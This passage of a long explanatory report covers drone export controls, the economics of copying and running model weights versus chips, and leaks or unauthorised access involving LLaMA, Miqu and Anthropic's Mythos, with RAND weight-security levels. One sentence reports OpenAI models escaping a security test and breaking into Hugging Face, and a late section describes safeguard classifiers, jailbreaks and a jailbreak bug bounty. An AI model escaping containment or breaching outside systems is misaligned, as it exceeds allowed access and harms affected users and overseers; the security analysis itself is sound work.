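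Russia's long-range attack drones began as an Iranian military design, but Russian factories build them with many commercial components. The newest versions have jet engines and outrun most Ukrainian interceptor drones. The Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* reports, citing the Ukrainian government, that Russia fired 530 jet-powered drones in August 2026 and had the capacity to launch up to 6,500 in November. This twelvefold rise probably overstates the growth, because the August figure counts launches and the November figure estimates capacity.

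### China's controls on parts

Both armies buy motors, sensors, batteries and radios from China, which gives Beijing more influence over the supply of drones than any US rule gives Washington. On 19 October 2026 China's commerce ministry announced revised export controls, which took effect on 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, lists the main thresholds. Exporters now need authorisation for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, autopilots designed for drones, engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power, and small jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust. For drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and handle strong gusts, exporters only have to file information before each shipment.

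El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026) reports that the rules also cover brushless motors that run at 48 volts or more and deliver at least three kilowatts in total and at least three kilowatts per kilogram, along with their speed controllers and certain carbon-fibre propellers. Motors this powerful lift heavy drones. FPV drones commonly run on batteries of about 25 volts, so the voltage threshold alone exempts most of their motors.

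*Licensed, not banned* (Vivdych, 2026) stresses that Beijing can still approve any of these sales. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the controls but listed parts they leave out, including anti-jamming antennas, navigation modules, stabilised cameras and the small motors that move control surfaces. Ukrainian investigators have found all of these in downed Russian drones. The jet-engine rule's effect on Russian production will depend on how Chinese officials treat applications from Russian buyers and from traders in third countries. In early December 2026, the rules were less than three weeks old, too new for production figures to show an effect.

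China has been stricter with the United States. In June 2026 it added ten American companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, to its export control list, as Thomson Reuters reports in *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Since 5 August it has reviewed every export of listed drone items to the United States case by case, with no simplified procedure, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).

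### American limits on foreign drones

The US government, meanwhile, has been trying to keep Chinese drones out. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve any radio device before anyone can sell it in the country, added all new foreign-made drones and critical drone parts to its Covered List of security risks. Mondaq's *FCC Covered List Expansions* notes that earlier entries named particular companies, such as Huawei, while this one is based on where the product is made. Owners may keep flying drones they already have, and shops may keep selling models the FCC approved before the change.

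In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that meet a domestic-content standard, and it added more exemptions in November (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*). DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel have asked the commission to reconsider their listing. The Pentagon opposes their request.

In August the FCC proposed to go further and bar many models it had already approved. Under the proposal, any one of seven capabilities would make a drone "military-grade". They include thermal cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Rescue teams use thermal cameras to find lost people, and farmers use sprayers, which the proposal also covers. The label has a real basis, since a thermal camera helps a soldier find targets at night, but it also takes in equipment that fire departments now treat as routine. The FCC received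 more than 3,000 public comments, many of them hostile. On 1 December, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the rule as proposed.

Tariffs add to the pressure. Since 3 September 2026 importers have paid 100 per cent on drones that weigh more than 25 kilograms or have thermal cameras, and 25 per cent on lighter ones, with lower rates for certain allies. Scott Mlakar, who runs a police and fire drone unit in Ohio, told The Business Times that the policy was protectionism and had nothing to do with national security. The administration answers that an army cannot rely on a rival's factories in wartime. Both claims can be true. Neither the tariffs nor the FCC's list makes drones harder to obtain outside the United States, and Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* found in November that most existing models were still on sale inside the country.

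### What stayed scarce

Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American historian of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that the decisive factor is whether innovation is open or closed. States kept nuclear weapons and other twentieth-century systems largely closed, while dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle and now drones belong to open innovation, in which ordinary people can buy a technology, tinker with it and find uses its makers never planned. She finds that violent groups favour tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and usually well behind the cutting edge, a description that closely fits a Phantom with a grenade under it.

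In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on drone policy at the Pentagon, argues that the adoption of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it well. Commercial demand lowers the cost of drones but does little to reduce the organisational change required, because a drone unit needs pilots, repair crews, a supply of munitions, and commanders who act on what the video shows.

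In Cronin's account, access alone gives small groups new power, whereas Horowitz's account implies that many who have access will gain little from it. Islamic State's first armed quadcopters support Cronin's account, since they needed only a few skilled people. The war in Ukraine better supports Horowitz's. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the sector of the front and the skill of the crew, so two units with identical drones can get very different results.

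Large, long-range aircraft also remain hard to obtain. A Reaper needs a powerful engine, satellite communications and ground crews, and a hobbyist cannot assemble one from phone parts. BIS still requires a licence to export a drone to almost any country if the drone can fly for three hours or more, or has certain advanced cameras, radars or motion sensors.

Jamming also makes protected radio links scarce. A consumer drone uses frequencies that anyone can look up, and a stronger transmitter can drown out its control signal or its satellite navigation. Anti-jamming antennas combine the signals from several elements to cancel those coming from the jammer's direction. Russia obtains these antennas from China, so access to them depends more on whether a supplier will sell them than on secret technology.

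Mass production may be the hardest of these to replace. Autopilot code can be copied for free, but each quadcopter needs a battery, a radio and four motors, and most of the factories that make these parts cheaply are in China. The US Commerce Department found in 2026 that American drone makers depended heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. Tariffs on some parts will not start until February 2027 because American factories cannot yet make enough of them.

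## What copying costs, and why the answer differs for chips and model weights

Model weights, like a drone's autopilot code, cost almost nothing to duplicate, whereas every AI chip, like every drone motor or battery, has to be made in a factory. A government that restricts both weights and chips is using one set of regulations for two quite different jobs.

### Three costs

Development cost is the cost of making the first working version of something. Copying cost is the cost of making another working copy, and running cost is the cost of the hardware and power needed to use a copy. Advanced AI is expensive to develop and often expensive to run, but it is not expensive to copy.

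Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate part of the development cost with this formula:

cost of a training run = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves during training. At 25 per cent utilisation, Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second, would take about 112 million chip-hours to complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation (15 to 35 per cent) and price ($1.50 to $3) give a cost of about $120 million to $560 million.

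The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. By the same study's estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only a tenth of that went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23 and 12 per cent respectively.

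Someone who copies the finished weights skips all of this spending. A rival who only learns which ideas worked should skip some of the experiments, and so spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

Chips are expensive to develop too, but each additional chip also costs a lot. IntuitionLabs, a commercial site, reports quotes of $31,000 to $32,000 for one version of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia publishes no list price for it. The manufacturing cost is lower because the quoted price includes Nvidia's profit, but buyers can't make the chip themselves to avoid paying that profit.

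### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a radio broadcast. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. Export controls are an attempt at exclusion, and they work best on goods that are both rival and excludable, as most goods on the old control lists were.

| Item | Cost of one more copy or user | Rival? | Excludable? |
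|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Tens of thousands of dollars | Yes | Yes, if sellers check buyers |
| Weights file | Close to nothing | No | Only while every holder keeps it private |
| Hosted model | The chip time for each answer | Yes, once the chips are busy | Yes, the provider can close an account |
| Public navigation signal | Nothing to the owner | No | Hardly, except by degrading or jamming it for everyone in an area |

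A hosted model needs both weights, which are non-rival, and chips, which are rival, so a provider with too few chips has to turn customers away. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot owned the weights, but making more copies of them would not have eased the shortage of computing power needed to run them.

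Model weights differ from chips because nobody can make a weights file private again once strangers have copies. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that, for this reason, restrictions by a single country are unlikely to contain open-weight models. It also observes that most countries lack the chips to train or host the largest models, so a country may have the file without being able to use it.

### A model with 2.8 trillion weights

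How separate they are depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and stores most of them in 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the expected file size is

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual files are somewhat larger. A complete copy on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. The 4-bit format adds one scaling factor for each small block of weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and some parts of the model are stored at higher precision.

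A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves 1.4 terabytes in a little over three hours. The actual files are somewhat larger and take about three and a half hours, or about a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. They fit on one pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive.

But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory attached directly to its AI chips. Each NVIDIA H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so 1.4 terabytes fills ten chips. The actual files need twelve, not counting the memory needed for the user's conversation. H200 servers usually come with eight chips, so the buyer needs two servers.

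vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used free program for running language models, reports similar requirements for newer hardware. Kimi K3 barely fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, each with about twice the memory of an H200. On the earlier B200 it needs at least sixteen.

ThePricer, a consumer price site, found an eight-chip H200 server listed at $318,117, so two servers, with sixteen chips in total, would cost about $636,000. Renting is cheaper to start with. IntuitionLabs cites an index price of $3.43 per H200-hour on 10 October 2026. At that rate, sixteen chips cost about $55 an hour, or about $480,000 for a full year. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so the sixteen chips alone can use about 11 kilowatts.

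A user could run Kimi K3 with less memory, but it would be very slow. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights, about 104 billion, for each token (a word or part of a word). At 4 bits each, those weights take up 52 gigabytes. But the selection changes from one token to the next, so all the weights have to be accessible. If the user kept them on a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second, loading the weights needed for each token would take about ten seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take nearly three hours. Many replies would take longer, since Kimi K3 always reasons at some length before it answers. An H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, roughly a thousand times as much as the drive.

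A host can charge each customer much less than the chips cost to rent, because the same chips work on many customers' requests at once. On the day of the release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies already offering the model through one marketplace, most of them at $15 per million tokens of output. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen of Nvidia's latest chips, and 370 with an add-on that speeds up generation. An hour of output at those speeds would cost between $6 and $20 from a host, plus a smaller charge for input. Renting sixteen B300 chips costs about $107 an hour.

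So a model of this size is cheap to copy but expensive to run. The running cost limits how many people can use a copy, and how much they can do with it, more than it keeps any particular group out. A criminal gang could rent sixteen H200s for a week for about $9,200, if it found a willing supplier. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need a data centre. The limit hardly applies to small models. One with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a good laptop.

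### How each control fails

A control on chips can leak all year and still be mostly effective, because the excluded users gain computing power only in proportion to the number of chips smuggled. If smugglers divert 1 per cent of the chips made in a year, these users get twelve of every 1,200 H200s, which together have just enough memory to hold one copy of Kimi K3.

Export control can also raise the price of the chips that get through. In April 2026, industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). By late October, an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about $900,000, roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. American rules only partly explain the second price, because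 Beijing was by then holding up most H200 imports itself. Publicly released model weights have no comparable scarcity price.

Now suppose that 50 organisations hold a copy of a secret weights file, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it to the public. One leak is enough, so the number that matters is the chance of at least one. If p is each holder's chance and n is the number of holders,

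chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p) is the chance that a given holder keeps the file safe for the year, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n holders do. With 50 holders and p at 1 per cent, that is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, which leaves a 39.5 per cent chance of a leak. Over three years, the chance of a leak rises to 78 per cent.

| Holders | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
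|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Weights have leaked before, but nobody knows the rate among organisations that guard a valuable model, and it presumably varies a lot. One careless holder can add more risk than many careful ones combined. If 49 holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 4.8 per cent. A fiftieth holder with a 20 per cent chance raises that to 24 per cent.

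The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful. Holders may use the same security software or face the same spy agency, so they tend to fail together. Suppose that half of each holder's 1 per cent risk comes from a single shared flaw that would expose all 50 at once. The chance of at least one leak then falls to about 23 per cent. If the shared flaw accounted for all of the risk, the chance would be 1 per cent, the same as for one holder. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a leak if each holder's total risk stays at 1 per cent, although a shared flaw may well raise that risk too.

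A third assumption is that the leak is public. If the thief keeps the file private, only one more organisation has it. That organisation may be the one the government worries about most, but hobbyists and small criminal groups are no closer to getting the file.

A control on weights can still work if a laboratory keeps the number of holders small and guards them well. With five holders, each carrying a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about half a per cent a year. But a laboratory that distributes copies widely can't expect the control to weaken gradually, as a control on chips does. This is a reasonable argument for serving foreign customers from a few secure sites.

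### Encryption software, 1991 to 2000

The United States has tried before to stop files from leaving the country. For most of the period after the Second World War, it classed encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. The fullest account here is *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Diffie and Landau both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, which affects their judgements more than their chronology.

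In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unscrambles a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Forty bits allow about a trillion keys, which a personal computer of the time could try in about a month. A 56-bit key takes 65,000 times as long.

By then a much stronger program was already abroad. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave friends a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to post on the internet. At his request, one of them marked a posting "US only". Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he believed the tag controlled where the posting went, when it was only advice. Volunteers around the world offered to help, and by September 1992 they had a second version running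 on several kinds of computer in about ten languages.

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal arms export and dropped the case in early 1996. Zimmermann writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that the investigation made PGP better known. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the publication, and maintained that its controls applied to source code in electronic form but not on paper.

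Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online, challenged that position in court. He argued that the export rules violated his right to free speech, and he won. On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling and called the rules a prepublication licensing scheme. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the court reasoned that programming languages are a form of speech, though not all software is expression.

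The victory stopped being a precedent that September, when the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A claim for model weights would be weaker anyway, because nobody reads a list of trillions of numbers the way programmers read source code.

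When the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, key length stopped being a major test. Mass-market products needed a single review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days, and people who posted open-source encryption only had to notify the government. Officials still required licences for many sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

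The government kept the export controls for nine years after PGP came out in 1991. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, and that it also held back encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so they often sold the weak version to everybody or left encryption out.

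The controls therefore continued to restrict companies long after they had stopped containing the file. Anyone who cared enough could have strong encryption from 1991, but most people used whatever came with their computer. In 2000 only a tiny share of the world's communications was encrypted. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to technical difficulty and weak demand, so the controls were not the only cause. When so few people encrypt anything, an agency can search bulk traffic for interesting messages much more easily, but this is far less useful for chasing one careful spy.

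They also explain why the policy collapsed when it did. The internet created a large commercial demand for encryption. Open-source software let foreign programmers easily add encryption to American programs exported without it. Congress was close to voting on a bill to loosen the rules, and European governments, alarmed by reports of American spying, were departing from American policy. PGP was one cause among several, though Zimmermann, who created it, gives it a larger role.

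Advanced model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, but they cost far more to develop and run. Zimmermann wrote most of PGP himself, missing five mortgage payments while he did, and it ran on an ordinary home computer. Chip controls affect the costs of both developing and running AI models, and the encryption controls had no equivalent. People could also learn from PGP's source code how to write their own encryption software. Zimmermann reports that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that this had particularly worried the agency. People can learn much less from a weights file about how to make the next model.

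### What doesn't copy for free

The main objection to treating copying as free is that somebody who copies a weights file doesn't get the engineers who run the model. Kimi K3 is a good test because the work needed to run it is well documented. Most of its layers compress the conversation into a fixed-size summary that they overwrite at every token. The usual method for reusing earlier work when a user sends a long document twice fails with this design, so programmers had to redesign that part of vLLM. Moonshot supplied code for this before the release, as vLLM (2026) acknowledged, and selected partners tested the system with Moonshot's approval. Nvidia and AMD also helped.

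The work roughly tripled Kimi K3's speed for a single user by adding a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, which Kimi K3 then checks in one pass. A thief with a closed model's weights would have no partners to help with such work, and might also have to work out the architecture from incomplete files.

But a good deal of know-how ends up in code, which is as easy to copy as weights. vLLM published its changes along with the extra model, and a user with the right hardware can now start Kimi K3 with one command. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also released some of its own serving tools. Anyone who steals a model with a similar design can use all of this. The objection is therefore strong for a closed model with an unusual design and weak for one that resembles public models.

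Serving many customers remains difficult either way. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use, according to Northflank, a company that sells hosting. The operator has to keep those chips busy and replace the ones that fail, which is harder with smuggled hardware because Nvidia refuses to service or support it. A firm needs all of this to compete with the model's owner, but a small group that wants one copy for its own use does not, so the objection hardly applies to such a group.

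A leaked model doesn't improve when its owner replaces the hosted version with a better one. Its holders can train it further on their own data, much as volunteers kept improving PGP, but to get the owner's next model they would have to steal it or pay to develop an equivalent themselves. They keep the leaked model permanently, but its value a year later depends on how soon they can get better ones by other routes.

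## Leaked weights and unauthorised access

Outsiders keep a leaked model permanently only if its weights leaked. Journalists and companies also use the word "leak" for events in which no weights get out. The owner's chance of undoing the damage depends on which of four things happened.

| Event | What outsiders get | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes the weights public | A working copy, for anyone with the hardware | No. Takedown requests remove some copies from websites but none from people's drives |
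| Somebody steals the weights and keeps them secret | A working copy, for the thief | Hardly ever. The owner may not know, and can't be sure that a recovered copy was the only one |
| People who aren't entitled to a hosted model use it | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, from then on, but the users keep the answers they already have |
| Documents about a model get out | Information | No, but there is no model to run |

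### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a non-commercial licence. Unlike OpenAI and Google, which kept the weights of their newest models private, Meta relied on recipients to keep their copies secure.

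This arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Torrents are a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

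LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest is 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about three hours. The smallest takes less than 20 minutes. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that within days, 4chan users were claiming to run the models on their own machines.

Meta did not deny the leak, acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended its decision to share the models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one GitHub page went offline after a copyright complaint. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

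Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. He had a point, because the licence still bound companies and universities that cared about the law. Most of the harms discussed that week were forecasts. According to CyberScoop, the model could easily be used for spam and disinformation, but adapting it to more harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill. Later that year Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so people soon had much less reason to seek out the leaked files.

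### Miqu, January 2024

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in a similar way at the end of January 2024. Somebody uploaded files under the name Miqu-1-70B, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Early testers found that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most tests. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

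Some people suspected that Mistral had planted the files as publicity. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, VentureBeat reported. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was quantised, with each weight stored in fewer bits to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner work out whose copy leaked. Watermarking may deter other employees from leaking a model, but it doesn't let the owner recover a file that has already leaked.

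A RAND study on securing model weights (2024) counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, citing reports on Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu. Neither company reported a break-in, and both had given copies to outsiders. The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of holders. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1 per cent risk of leaking a file, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent.

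### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and offered only hosted access. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations could use it for defensive work. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using it since the day of the announcement.

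Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

All other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and the group found the model partly from what it knew about the company's habits. The members said they were curious and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Bloomberg had screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but much weaker evidence of how the group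 had used it over two weeks.

None of this suggests that any weights left Anthropic's control. The group sent requests and received answers, as a customer would, which is all a live demonstration requires. To copy the weights, it would have needed separate access to the systems that store them. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) is therefore misleading, although the article itself describes access rather than a leak.

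A host can stop this kind of access by closing accounts or switching the model off. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. But a host can't take back answers a model has already given. In testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and anybody who learns of such a flaw can exploit it until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry.

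David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of copies of a model's weights, but a host can still cut off a person who misuses an account. Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence for this, and the forum relied on a contractor's help, so its access is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has done.

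### The exposed drafts, March 2026

Anthropic had already exposed information about Mythos in late March, when a default setting in its web publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The files included draft announcements of the model. Two versions of one draft were identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other called it Capybara. In both, Anthropic described a model larger and more capable than its existing Opus line, far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and very expensive to run. After *Fortune* published the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called the files early drafts.

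Competitors learned from the drafts what Anthropic was about to release, but nobody got a model. The drafts were essentially publicity, and technical documents could have done more damage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep its weights in one guarded place, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A rival that obtained it would still need chips and time to train its own model.

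### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 study, RAND set out five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker the system can probably stop. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies for the study.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
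| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | The handful of targets such a state wants most |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND lists minimum measures for each. It warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, since attackers can steal a less secure copy of a well-defended file. The levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, so a company at SL2 could keep out most opportunistic hackers and still lose its weights to a customer's employee, as Mistral did.

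Some specialists insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to something like the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which RAND includes at SL4. The idea takes advantage of the size of the file:

time to copy = file size in bits ÷ permitted bits per second

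Copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3, for example, would take about 130 days under a limit of 1 megabit per second, compared with about three hours at 1 gigabit. Text answers are much smaller, so in principle a limit can let them through while making bulk copying very slow. Some of RAND's specialists considered such a limit extremely useful, while others said it would not work and would seriously interfere with legitimate use.

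Specialists disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What developers say about their own security

In 2026 no leading developer seems to have published a RAND security level for itself. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires at SL5, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it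 had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally, arguing that if one careful company paused to meet it while others carried on, the least protected developers would set the pace. This problem is real, but without a commitment, the recommendation is not evidence that any developer has reached SL4.

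The most specific public estimate appeared in the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI replied that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema describes.

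If the rating is right, China's intelligence services could probably steal either company's weights with a serious effort. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters a good deal for criminal groups, because SL3 is meant to stop them.

### No confirmed theft

As of 5 December 2026, public reporting contains no confirmed case of an attacker stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The *Financial Times* described vulnerability to theft, and the Mythos Preview group had access to the model but no copy of its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports Hugging Face's warning that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but mentions no stolen weights. But the incident casts some doubt on RAND's categories, which sorted attackers by the skill and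 resources available to them in 2024. A small group that can use capable AI agents may no longer belong near the bottom of the scale.

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that nobody has published such weights, because a file that anyone can download doesn't stay secret for long. It is much weaker evidence that no government has stolen them. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep both the theft and the file secret.

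## Using a hosted model from abroad: the June 2026 directive on Fable and Mythos

People outside the United States usually use the best American models through hosted access, because the developers do not release the weights. Customers use the model without receiving a copy of it, and the provider can filter and record their prompts, limit who may ask what, or switch the model off.

In June 2026 the US government used export law to control this route for the first time. The controls lasted eighteen days and raised the unsettled legal question of whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

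### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic released its most capable models in stages, starting in April with a restricted preview of Mythos as part of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two successors, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, because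 some attacks can only be detected across many requests.

Classifiers make mistakes, and users can sometimes get past them by wording a request a certain way, which is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Because classifiers can be bypassed, Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who slipped slightly past the filter would still be some way from anything dangerous. In a bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The US government also tested Fable 5. A person close to the company said that officials had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*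 (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

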